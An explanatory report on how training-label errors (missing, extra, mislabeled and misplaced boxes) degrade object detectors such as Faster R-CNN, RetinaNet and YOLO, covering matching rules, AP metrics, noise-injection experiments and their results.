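# How object detectors degrade under missing, extra, mislabeled and misplaced training boxes

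## How a detector learns from labeled boxes

An object detector finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score that ranks it against the detector's other predictions. Self-driving cars need detectors to locate pedestrians, and doctors can use them to locate abnormal tissue in X-rays.

A detector learns from thousands of images in which people or other models have drawn boxes around objects and labeled them. Training adjusts the detector until its own boxes come close to these. Any large collection contains some wrong boxes, and their effect on the detector depends on how training uses them.

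### What an annotation contains

A bounding box is a rectangle around one object, stored as coordinates and a class name. Much detector research uses the boxes in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of 328,000 photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) described in *Microsoft COCO*. Its first release covered 80 classes. Its images contain 7.7 labeled objects on average, compared with 2.3 in the older PASCAL VOC dataset.

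COCO's file format gives each object one record. A sample record in AWS's *The COCO dataset format* has an image number, a class number, an outline, a crowd flag and four box numbers: 19.23, 383.18, 314.5 and 244.46. NVIDIA's *Data Annotation Format* lists their order as x, y, width and height. So the top-left corner of this box is about 19 pixels from the left edge of the image and 383 from the top, and the box is roughly 315 pixels wide and 244 high.

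COCO's paid annotators spent more than 70,000 hours making such records. For each image, eight annotators looked for the classes present and eight marked the individual objects. One annotator then traced each object's outline, and three to five others checked it. The boxes came from these outlines. Even the dataset's creators, acting as expert annotators, often disagreed about whether a class was present in an image. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports that errors remain even in the quality-controlled 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

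Training and testing both need a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and it falls quickly as one box shifts away from the other. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by 20 pixels, the old and new positions share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.67. A shift of 33 pixels lowers the IoU to about 0.5.

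### One training step

An image has perhaps seven labeled objects, but a detector has to make predictions for thousands of candidate regions. Training therefore starts by matching these regions to the labels. Regions treated as objects are positive examples, and those treated as background are negative examples.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) lays a grid of preset rectangles, called anchors, over the image. Each grid position gets nine anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000. Training drops those that cross the image's edge, which leaves about 6,000. An anchor becomes a positive if its IoU with any labeled box is above 0.7. The anchor that best fits a given labeled box also becomes a positive, however poor the fit, so that an awkwardly shaped object still gets one. Any other anchor becomes a negative if its IoU with every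 labeled box is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest.

Negatives vastly outnumber positives. To keep them from dominating, each step draws only 256 anchors from an image, at most half of them positives, and fills any shortfall with negatives. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, then has two parts:

L = (1/N) Σ L_cls(pᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/M) Σ yᵢ L_box(tᵢ, vᵢ)

The first sum, for classification, compares pᵢ, the predicted probability that anchor i holds an object, with yᵢ, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The second sum, for box coordinates, compares the predicted coordinates tᵢ with the coordinates vᵢ of the matched labeled box, both expressed as offsets from the anchor. N and M scale the two sums, and λ sets their balance. Since yᵢ multiplies every term of the second sum, negatives add nothing to it, so background regions affect what the detector recognizes but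 don't directly affect where it puts its boxes.

These steps produce only a list of regions likely to contain an object. Faster R-CNN discards near-duplicates, keeps about 2,000 regions per image, and passes them to a second network, which *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) had introduced. This network matches the regions to the same labeled boxes again, but with different IoU thresholds. Each training step uses 64 regions per image. A quarter are positives, which have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labeled box, and the rest are negatives, whose best IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. The classification part now chooses among all the classes plus "background". The box part has a separate set of outputs for each class, and training adjusts only the set for the labeled class.

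Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. A one-stage detector predicts classes and boxes in a single pass. Early one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD were fast but less accurate than two-stage detectors. RetinaNet, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, was the first one-stage detector to match the best two-stage detectors on COCO. It evaluates around 100,000 candidate locations per image, compared with one or two thousand in the second stage of a two-stage detector. Anchors whose IoU with a labeled box is 0.5 or more are positives, those below 0.4 are negatives, and training ignores those in between. Instead of sampling anchors, RetinaNet includes every negative in the loss and uses a formula called focal loss to reduce the weight of the easy ones.

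The two designs differ in two ways that matter for label errors: how often they use the labels and how many background regions they learn from. A two-stage detector uses every labeled box twice, once to learn where to look and once to learn what is there. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Universal Noise Annotation* that this double use makes it more sensitive to bad labels.

Matching rules have changed since 2017, and the changes have measurably affected accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2019) compared RetinaNet with FCOS, a one-stage detector that has no anchors and takes its positives from points inside the labeled box. The two detectors were practically level when they used the same matching rule. Switching a RetinaNet with one anchor per location to FCOS's rule raised its main COCO accuracy score from 37.0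 to 37.8 percent, and switching FCOS to RetinaNet's rule lowered its score from 37.8 to 36.9 percent.

Many newer one-stage detectors make the match depend on the detector's own current predictions. In the rule of Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *TOOD*, each candidate gets the value

t = s^α × u^β

where s is its predicted score for the labeled class, u is the IoU between its predicted box and the labeled one, and α and β set their relative weight. The candidates with the highest t become positives and the others negatives. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, still use this rule in a current detector. They consider candidates whose center lies inside the labeled box, then keep the top ten for one output branch and a single one for the other. Under the plain rule a tiny object might contain no candidate center at all and so contribute nothing to training, even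 with a perfect label. YOLO26 enlarges very small boxes while it looks for candidates, to prevent exactly that.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that pairs each labeled box with exactly one prediction. It chooses the pairing with the lowest total mismatch in class and position, and trains all the remaining predictions to output "no object".

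These rules all treat a region that matches no labeled box as background, except for the regions that some of them ignore. The training signal is therefore the same whether an annotator overlooked a car or correctly found nothing there.

### Four ways a box can be wrong

Ryoo and colleagues sort annotation errors into four types. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) and *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) list the same four under other names. Each type enters the training step at a different point.

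A missing box is a real object that nobody labeled. The regions that cover it match no label and are treated as negatives, so the classification part learns to lower the score for an appearance the detector should find. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) calls this an incorrect training signal. The box part receives no signal from these regions. How often the incorrect signal occurs depends on the sampling. A two-stage detector draws a couple of hundred regions from thousands and may miss those on the unlabeled object, whereas RetinaNet uses them every time. Girshick's lower limit of 0.1 also happens to give some protection. If the unlabeled object stands well apart from every labeled box, regions on it have an IoU of 0 with all labels, so the second stage never draws them as background.

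An extra box is a labeled box where there is no object of any listed class. Ryoo and colleagues give the example of an Apple computer's logo labeled as an apple. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, found a street light in COCO labeled as a traffic light. An extra box turns regions that should be negatives into positives. Both parts of the loss then have a false target, because the detector is also trained to fit a box around something it shouldn't report.

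In the same COCO photograph, a bus has a correctly placed box but the wrong class label, "truck". Matching by overlap still picks the right regions, but training the classification part raises the score for "truck" and lowers it for "bus". Ryoo and colleagues hold that a wrong class also disturbs the placing of boxes. In Girshick's network, this happens because the bus's dimensions are used to train the outputs reserved for trucks. The effect isn't universal, because RetinaNet has one set of box outputs for all classes, and the first stage of Faster R-CNN learns only "object or not", without using the class name. Under TOOD's rule, the wrong label can also affect matching, because candidates are ranked using s, which is now the score for the wrong class.

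A shifted box sits on a real object but has the wrong position or size. If the error is small, the matching hardly changes and only the box part learns something false. Larger errors change the matching. If the label for an object 100 pixels square sits 40 pixels too far to one side, a region that fits the object perfectly has an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43, with that label. Girshick's second stage would count this region as background, while RetinaNet would ignore it. Shifted boxes are also harder to catch afterwards. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* tested automatic checks that detected wrong classes reliably but were less reliable at detecting wrong positions.

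### How accuracy is measured

Evaluators score a trained detector by running it on test images and comparing its predictions with the labeled boxes. A prediction is correct if its IoU with a labeled box of the same class reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Each labeled box can match only one prediction, so a second prediction for the same car is an error. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labeled objects that the detector finds.

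Both depend on how far down the ranking one goes. Chan and colleagues work through an image with two real cars and three "car" predictions, in order of confidence score:

| Confidence score | IoU with a labeled car | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.73 | right | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.63 | 0 | wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.47 | 0.60 | right | 2/3 | 1 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the height of the curve at each level of recall is the best precision at that recall or any higher one. The height is therefore 1 over the first half of the recall axis and 2/3 over the second, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83.

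Confidence scores affect AP only through the order in which they rank the predictions. If the wrong prediction had come last, AP would be 1, and if it had come first, AP would be 0.67. Halving all three scores would not change AP. Ryoo and colleagues observed that noisy labels tend to lower a detector's confidence scores, and that AP may not fully reflect the drop. A camera system that acts only on predictions above a fixed score could therefore start missing objects while its AP stays high.

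Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. It does not weight mistakes by how serious they are. Chan and colleagues show two sets of predictions for one street scene. The first misses a person and falsely reports a train, while the second finds the person but labels a bus as a train. Both have an mAP of 0.57 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

AP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC traditionally uses a single threshold of 0.5. COCO's main score, often called just AP, is an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and evaluation software such as MMEval's *coco detection* defaults to that range. In the example with two cars, both right predictions pass at thresholds of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and AP is 0.83. Only the box with an IoU of 0.73 passes at 0.65 and 0.7, and AP is 0.5. Neither passes from 0.75 upward, and AP is 0. The average over all ten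 thresholds, calculated here from Chan and colleagues' three predictions, is about 0.35.

Real detectors also score higher at IoU 0.5 than on the COCO average, which covers IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The Faster R-CNN that Ryoo and colleagues trained on COCO's original labels reached an mAP of 58.1 percent at 0.5 and 37.4 percent on the COCO average. A detector whose boxes have all shifted by a few pixels can keep its score at 0.5 and still lose much of its COCO average, so losses on the two metrics can't be compared directly.

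## How experiments inject errors and count them

To measure how labeling errors affect a detector, researchers deliberately add errors to a well-labeled training set. They corrupt a known share of its boxes (the noise rate) with one type of error, train a detector on the result, and score it on test images whose labels they left unchanged. They repeat the training at other noise rates and compare each score with that of a detector trained on the original labels.

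Researchers could collect real mistakes instead of injecting errors, but Ryoo and colleagues point out that relabeling images for detection is expensive and that nobody can control the errors in an already noisy dataset. With injection, researchers can add a known amount of one type of error at a time, though these errors may not look much like the mistakes people make.

### Six designs

Six studies from 2018 to 2024 each tested several types of error. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) introduced errors into the labels of their new pedestrian dataset to find out how much annotation quality mattered. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, wanted to train on labels produced by another detector. Chan and colleagues (2023) built a tool that injects faults into any dataset in COCO's format, and Ryoo and colleagues (2023)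 proposed a benchmark that combines all four error types. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used aerial photographs whose objects average 12.7 pixels in size in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*. Michielsen (2024) tested the most varied set of noise rates in *Every human makes mistakes*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

To create wrong class labels, most of the experiments used symmetric flips, which replace the correct class with any of the others with equal probability. Pair flips always change a given class to the same wrong class.

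| Study | Data | Detectors | Injection rules | Noise rates | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | EuroCity Persons, daytime street scenes | Faster R-CNN; R-FCN (also two-stage) for missing boxes only | Missing: delete. Extra: put a box of the same size at a random place, or add false alarms from a half-trained detector. Shifted: move 4 pixels vertically and 4 horizontally | Missing 10, 25%; extra 20, 50% (random) or 10% (false alarms); shifted 10, 20, 50% | Not stated |
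| Chadwick and Newman | KITTI, street scenes filmed from a car; 5,985 training images | SSD | Missing: delete. Extra: add one random box to an image. Wrong class: pair flips of every label in an image. Shifted: move and rescale by normally distributed amounts | 25, 50% of boxes (missing, shifted) or of images (extra, wrong class) | Not stated |
| Chan and colleagues | COCO-Traffic, 11,544 training images; CARLA, 1,600 simulated street scenes; VinChest, 3,296 chest X-rays | Two versions of YOLOv3; Faster R-CNN | Missing: delete. Extra: copy a box to a random place. Wrong class: swap for another class, or for one from a different broad group. Shifted: reposition at random and shrink by 30% | 10, 30% | 20 |
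| Ryoo and colleagues | COCO | Faster R-CNN; five others for combined errors | Missing: delete. Extra: random class at a random place. Wrong class: symmetric flips. Shifted: a new rule, meant to be milder than earlier ones | 5, 10, 15, 20%; combined errors up to 40% | Not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | AI-TOD-v2.0, 28,036 aerial images | FCOS; Faster R-CNN for wrong classes and shifts | Missing: delete. Extra: random box and class. Wrong class: symmetric flips. Shifted: move and resize every box by up to the stated percentage of its size | 10 to 40%; up to 60% for missing and extra boxes | Not stated |
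| Michielsen | Pascal VOC 2012, 17,125 images; VisDrone, 7,019 drone images; Brain Tumor, 1,116 scans | YOLOv8; Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC only | Missing: delete. Extra: small or large random boxes. Wrong class: symmetric flips. Shifted: move the center by up to 10% of the image's width and height, resize by up to 10% | 10 to 50% in steps of 10 | 3 for YOLOv8 on Pascal VOC; 1 for the rest |

Error-injection rules with the same name can do quite different damage. If Chan and colleagues' tool moves a box far from its object, the detector gets both a missing box and an extra box, a harsher error than a box drawn slightly off. Braun and colleagues' two kinds of extra box also differ. A random rectangle often covers plain road, while a detector's false alarm tends to cover something that looks like a pedestrian.

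Michielsen's procedure for deleting boxes chooses a random image and then a random box within it, so an object alone in its image is more likely to lose its label than one that shares its image with many others. In Pascal VOC, the first 10 percent of deletions includes about 161 cats and 126 chairs, but the fifth 10 percent includes 112 cats and 192 chairs, as expected if cats appear alone more often than chairs. Higher noise rates therefore remove a different mix of objects, as well as more of them.

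None of the six deliberately swaps labels between classes that look alike, such as buses and trucks, although Chadwick and Newman describe this error as especially relevant to automatic labeling. Michielsen left this error out for lack of time. Ryoo and colleagues chose symmetric flips because anything more realistic would need separate settings for each dataset.

### What a percentage counts

Chan and colleagues first put a single fault into each of 10 or 30 percent of their training images and found no significant change in mAP, because too few boxes were corrupted. COCO-Traffic has 83,609 boxes in its 11,544 training images, so one fault in each of 10 percent of the images corrupts 1,154 boxes, or 1.4 percent. They then set the fault rate as a percentage of boxes instead of images.

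The conversion depends on how crowded the images are:

box-based rate = image-based rate × (corrupted boxes per affected image / average boxes per image)

By this formula, one fault in 10 percent of images would corrupt about 9.6 percent of the boxes in Michielsen's Brain Tumor data, which has barely more than one box per image. In VisDrone, with about 54 boxes per image, it would corrupt 0.2 percent. (Both figures are calculated here from the sizes of the datasets.)

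Chadwick and Newman count some errors per box and others per image in the same set of results. At a probability of 0.5, their missing-box test deletes half of all the boxes, while their extra-box test adds one box to half of the images. Their wrong-class test changes every label in half of the images, so no image has both correct and wrong labels. They warn that these differences make the error types hard to compare.

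Error rates based on box counts can also be ambiguous. Extra boxes enlarge the total, so adding 50 for every 100 real ones makes a third of the final labels false. In Ryoo and colleagues' combined test, "20 percent" means 20 percent of each error type. If the errors fall on different boxes, the test damages 60 of every 100 original boxes and adds 20 extra ones.

Percentages are most confusing for shifted boxes, because they can describe how many boxes move or how far. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 30 percent box noise means that every box is shifted by up to 30 percent of its width and height and resized by up to 30 percent. This leaves hardly any accurate boxes, as they note, whereas making 30 percent of class labels wrong leaves the other 70 percent right. Their finding that shifts hurt far more than missing boxes may partly reflect this way of counting.

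Michielsen also describes a 10 percent shift, but the thesis's pseudo-code measures it relative to the whole image. The next table compares three tests that could all be labeled "10 percent", using a 100×100-pixel object in a 500×500-pixel image. The IoU values were calculated for this report and leave out changes in box size.

| Rule | Boxes moved | Largest shift in each direction | Lowest IoU with the original box |
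|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 1 in 10 | 4 pixels | 0.85 |
| Zhu and colleagues | All | 10 pixels | 0.68 |
| Michielsen | 1 in 10 | 50 pixels | 0.14 |

On Pascal VOC, Michielsen measured a mean IoU of about 0.55 between shifted and original boxes. Many of the shifted boxes would fail the usual test for a correct prediction, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

The studies also report losses in different units. Braun and colleagues use a log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. They count a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. Chadwick and Newman report AP for cars alone, using KITTI's evaluation code. Ryoo and colleagues mainly use the COCO average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Michielsen mainly uses it too, but graphs each loss as a percentage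 of the clean score, so a fall from 40 to 38 appears as a loss of 5 percent instead of two points.

Chan and colleagues use their own metric alongside mAP. It leaves out objects that the detector got wrong even after training on clean labels, and it weights errors between broad groups, such as confusing a traffic light with a vehicle, four times as heavily as errors within a group.

### Zero injected noise is not zero error

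Experiments measure each loss against a detector trained on the original labels, which also contain errors. Braun and colleagues estimated how many pedestrians were missing from their test labels by comparing the labels with a detector's output. They found 230 unlabeled pedestrians and, allowing for others that the detector had also missed, estimated the total at 329, or 0.7 percent of about 48,000 pedestrians.

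Most datasets are much less clean than that. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets. Annotators marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven people voted on each object's class. The work covered COCO's validation images, KITTI's training images, and both the training and validation images of Pascal VOC and of Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. For Cityscapes' training images, annotators only added objects that the original labels lacked. Experts then checked a sample of images for objects still missing.

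| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Part of the increase comes from different labeling rules rather than oversight. KITTI has some regions marked "don't care", and COCO's annotators could label a crowd as one group, whereas the new labels cover every object separately.

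Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main source of label errors, which is true when they count every object whose class probability, based on the votes, is at least 0.5. By that count, missing boxes in COCO equal 44.1 percent of the original number of boxes, misplaced boxes 21.0 percent and wrong classes 0.7 percent. But when they count only objects at least 40 pixels high with a probability of 0.8 or more, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Most of the missing boxes belong to objects that are small or hard to identify.

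The error rate reported for COCO depends heavily on what counts as an error. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that put the share of faulty annotations in COCO at 37 percent. Two counts by Penquitt and colleagues come to about 66 percent and 17 percent.

Injection experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. If COCO's training labels miss 13.1 percent of objects, as its validation labels do, then deleting another 10 percent of the boxes raises the missing share from about 13 to 22 percent (calculated here). The experiment measures only the effect of that increase, not the effect of the original 13 percent. Wrong class labels are less common in the original data. The experts found them on only 3.9 percent of the original COCO boxes they checked, so an injected rate of 20 percent is about five times the natural rate.

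Flawed test labels distort the result further. In particular, unlabeled objects in the test set can hide part of the damage done by missing training boxes. Suppose a test set contains 100 labeled cars and 15 unlabeled ones. A detector trained on clean data finds 90 of the labeled cars and 12 of the unlabeled ones. After training with missing boxes, it finds 80 and 4. Its recall over all the cars falls from 89 to 73 percent, but its measured recall falls only from 90 to 80 percent because the evaluation includes only labeled cars. The evaluation also counts correctly detected unlabeled cars as false alarms, so the better detector loses more precision, with 12 such detections against 4.

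Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels. On COCO's images, Faster R-CNN's COCO average dropped from 47.1 to 43.1 percent, mainly because the new labels include many small objects that detectors miss. They describe the rankings as largely stable. On COCO, only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places, but the gaps between scores changed. The lead of RT-DETR, a relative of DETR, over YOLO-World shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4. KITTI is an exception. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from fourth place to first, while detectors trained on KITTI's own labels lost more than half their scores.

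The new labels also test how realistic injected errors are. Automatic checks that had worked well on injected errors did poorly at finding the real ones, and ranking a detector's unmatched predictions by confidence score worked better than any of these checks.

Zhu and colleagues could measure the effect of real errors directly because their aerial dataset has both old and corrected labels for the same images. FCOS scored 14.8 percent COCO average precision after training on the old labels and 15.8 percent after training on the corrected ones. They tested both models on corrected labels.

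### How much scores vary between runs

A gap of one point could also be due to chance. Training starts from partly random weights and shows the images in random order, so two runs on identical labels produce slightly different detectors. Injecting errors adds more randomness, because each random draw corrupts a different set of boxes.

A single rare class can noticeably change a detector's mAP. When Zhu and colleagues gave 10 percent of the boxes a wrong class, FCOS's mAP rose from 15.8 to 16.5 percent; when they mislabeled 20 percent, it fell to 14.9. Windmills, one of eight classes, account for about 0.5 of the 0.7-point rise (calculated here), because their AP went from 1.1 to 5.0. The dataset has few windmills, and Zhu and colleagues say that scores for such rare classes are close to random.

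In Chadwick and Newman's experiments, too, AP doesn't fall steadily as errors increase. For cars, it was 0.629 on clean labels, 0.560 with extra boxes in a quarter of the images, and 0.587 with extra boxes in half of them.

Only Chan and colleagues repeated every experiment many times. They ran each one 20 times, which took a month of computing, and report 95 percent confidence intervals. Michielsen's main experiment has three runs per setting, and the averages of two sets of runs on uncorrupted Pascal VOC labels still differed slightly, at 0.54 and 0.55. For the same amount of scatter, a confidence interval from three runs is about five times as wide as one from 20 (calculated here with the standard formula), and a single run gives no interval. Michielsen urges caution about three of the thesis's conclusions because they rest on single runs: that errors do more harm in small datasets, that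 they do more harm to small objects, and that Faster R-CNN is more sensitive than YOLOv8.

Braun and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for their results with damaged labels, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. They split the data into training and test images in 20 different ways, and the log-average miss rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.4 points. Reruns on the full dataset should vary less, because those detectors were trained on only 15,000 pedestrians and the test images changed with each split. Even so, differences of a few tenths of a point, like the 0.2 they measured after shifting 10 percent of the boxes, are too small to interpret.

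Ryoo and colleagues report scores that look steadier, although they don't state how many runs produced them. They raised the noise rate in four steps for each of the four error types, and mAP fell at all 16 steps. Chance alone would almost never produce that pattern, so the downward trends are probably real even where neighboring scores differ by only 0.1 point.

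## Missing boxes

An unlabeled object harms training in two ways. The detector has one fewer positive example to learn from, and it may be trained to classify the object as background. A smaller dataset with complete labels would cause only the first harm. On Pascal VOC, the two harms are about equally large.

### How much each harm costs

In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues deleted 30, 40 or 50 percent of the boxes in Pascal VOC, evenly across classes, but kept at least one box in every image. They first trained a Fast R-CNN in the usual way, so regions on the deleted objects counted as background. They then repeated the training but ignored those regions. Both detectors had fewer positive examples, but only the first was trained to treat the deleted objects as background, so comparing them separates the harm caused by each problem. The second training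 run requires knowing where the missing boxes are, so it can't be done on a dataset whose boxes were never drawn.

| Boxes deleted | mAP, usual training | mAP, deleted objects ignored | Total loss | Loss from fewer positives | Loss from false background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.28 | – | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.75 | 79.26 | 4.53 | 2.02 (45%) | 2.51 (55%) |
| 40% | 74.62 | 77.50 | 6.66 | 3.78 (57%) | 2.88 (43%) |
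| 50% | 69.11 | 74.54 | 12.17 | 6.74 (55%) | 5.43 (45%) |

The mAP values use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the last three columns were calculated for this report. The shares are approximate because the paper reports no repeat runs. If the score of 79.26 had been half a point lower, having fewer positives would account for 56 percent of the loss at the 30 percent rate, rather than 45 percent.

These detectors took their candidate regions from a first stage that was already trained, so the table mainly shows the effect on the second stage. Missing boxes seem to have little effect on the first stage. When Wu and colleagues trained it with 30 percent of the boxes missing and gave the second stage complete labels, accuracy did not change. In the supplement to *SparseDet* (2022), Suri, Rambhatla and colleagues removed 70 percent of the boxes, and the share of objects that their first stage covered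 fell only from 0.83 to 0.79.

Braun and colleagues provide a second estimate, from pedestrian detection. Their Faster R-CNN had a log-average miss rate of 9.4 percent with complete labels and 11.7 percent after they deleted a quarter of the boxes. When they instead trained on 75 percent of the data with labels intact, the miss rate was 10.0 percent. By this comparison, having fewer examples accounts for about 0.6 points of the 2.3-point increase, and false background accounts for the other 1.7, or roughly three quarters (calculated here). The 0.6 may be too high, because the smaller dataset also had less real background to learn from.

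Dataset size could explain why false background matters more on EuroCity Persons than on Pascal VOC. EuroCity Persons has about 110,000 pedestrians in its training set, so removing a quarter of them still leaves plenty of examples to train on. Pascal VOC's 2012 edition averages only about 2,000 boxes per class.

### Losses on other datasets

Most experiments measured only the total loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested RetinaNet on Pascal VOC in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020). They removed one box per image, then half the boxes, then all but one, and always left at least one box in every image.

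| Study | Data and detector | Metric | Complete labels | With missing boxes | Share of score lost at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoo and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 37.4 | 36.8 at 10%; 36.1 at 20% | 3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pascal VOC, Fast R-CNN | mAP, IoU 0.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 at 30%; 69.1 at 50% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pascal VOC, RetinaNet | mAP, IoU 0.5 | 76.8 | 71.6 at 21%; 67.4 at 39%; 59.8 at 65% | 22% |
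| Michielsen | Pascal VOC, YOLOv8 | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 54.1 | 51.9 at 30%; 52.2 at 40%; 46.2 at 50% | 15% |
| Michielsen | VisDrone, YOLOv8 | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 24.6 | 17.4 at 50% | 29% |
| Chadwick and Newman | KITTI, SSD | AP for cars, IoU 0.7 | 62.9 | 59.3 at 25%; 51.8 at 50% | 18% |

The last column was calculated for this report. Detectors usually keep more than 80 percent of their score when half the boxes are missing. On COCO, a 20 percent noise rate lowers the score by 1.3 points. Several of the curves get steeper as more boxes are removed. On KITTI, deleting the first 25 percent of boxes lowers the score by 3.6 points, and deleting the next 25 percent lowers it by another 7.5. YOLOv8's score on Pascal VOC hardly changes between 30 and 40 percent and then drops six points, though its three runs varied noticeably at rates from 20 to 40 percent.

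The exception is VisDrone, where YOLOv8 lost accuracy steadily and ended with about twice the relative loss it had on Pascal VOC. Michielsen attributes this to the small objects in drone images, which are harder to learn. VisDrone images are also crowded, so deleting half the boxes leaves about 27 unlabeled objects per image. In Zhu and colleagues' photographs of tiny objects, missing boxes did much less harm than shifted ones, though the study counted the two differently.

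Small datasets may also be more sensitive to missing boxes. On the Brain Tumor data, YOLOv8 lost about 10 percent of its score when 10 percent of the boxes were missing. Like the VisDrone result, this comes from a single run, and the score was somewhat higher when 20 or 30 percent were missing. Within Pascal VOC, the "person" class lost by far the most boxes but was still among the least affected, presumably because so many examples remained.

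### Why the loss is so small

Plentiful examples and random sampling both help protect detectors from missing boxes. The first stage of Faster R-CNN samples 256 anchors from about 6,000. If 20 anchors fit an unlabeled object well, a training step draws fewer than one of them on average (calculated here). The second stage is less protected because the regions it receives are concentrated on objects, including unlabeled ones.

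The most important reason is probably that AP depends only on the ranking of predictions. A simple model, worked out here, shows why missing boxes can leave that ranking intact. Suppose a share m of a class's objects is unlabeled, and nothing about an object's appearance reveals whether it has a label. Among regions that clearly show such an object, training counts 1 − m as positives and m as background. If the detector gives them all the score p, the average classification loss is

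−(1 − m) log p − m log(1 − p)

The expected loss is smallest when the predicted score p equals 1 − m, where m is the fraction of objects left unlabeled. With 30 percent of the cars unlabeled, the score for a clear car falls from nearly 1 to about 0.7. Plain road stays near 0, so the cars still rank first.

The same holds for ambiguous regions. If a region with a certain appearance is a real car with probability q, it has a labeled box with probability (1 − m)q, so its score falls from q to (1 − m)q. Every score for the class shrinks by the same factor, so their order and the AP don't change. The value of m can differ between classes without affecting mAP, because evaluators compute AP for each class separately.

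Wu and colleagues saw much the same in real detectors. A detector trained with 30 percent of the boxes missing performed nearly as well as one trained with all of them when they counted every prediction, but the gap grew as they discarded predictions with low scores. In example images from a detector trained with 40 percent missing, the predicted boxes were still well placed but had clearly lower scores.

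They also checked whether the detector had memorized which objects lacked labels. If it had, it would have rejected those objects in the training images, and its mAP there should have been around 70 percent, but it was 84 percent. The detector gave unlabeled objects fairly high scores even though training had repeatedly treated them as background.

Ryoo and colleagues broke down the errors of their COCO detector with TIDE, a tool that estimates how much AP would rise if a detector stopped making one kind of error. With 20 percent of the boxes missing, the possible gain from finding missed objects rose only from 8.0 to 8.3 points at IoU 0.5. The possible gain from correcting classes rose from 3.8 to 4.3, so training on unlabeled objects had done more than make the detector overlook more of them.

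The model leaves out the loss of positive examples, and it assumes that annotators miss objects at random. Real omissions are mostly small or hard to identify, as Penquitt and colleagues found. Suppose annotators miss 70 percent of distant cars but only 5 percent of near ones. A region that is a distant car with 80 percent probability would get a score of 0.24. A doubtful region with only a 30 percent chance of being a near car would get 0.29 and outrank it. AP would then fall even with unlimited training data. Experiments that delete boxes at random may therefore underestimate the harm from real omissions. (Deleting every box of one class sets m to 1 for that class and drives its scores to 0, a case for the section on choosing which boxes to corrupt.)

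### What happens at a fixed threshold

The lower scores do matter to a system with a fixed cutoff, such as one that brakes only for objects scoring at least 0.5. The next table shows the model applied to three cars and a shadow that looks like a car.

| | Complete labels | 30% unlabeled | 50% unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of clear car | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Score of partly hidden car | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
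| Score of distant car | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Score of shadow | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| AP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cars reported at a threshold of 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With half the labels missing, the system reports no cars, but its AP is still perfect. These numbers are invented, and real scores won't shrink this neatly.

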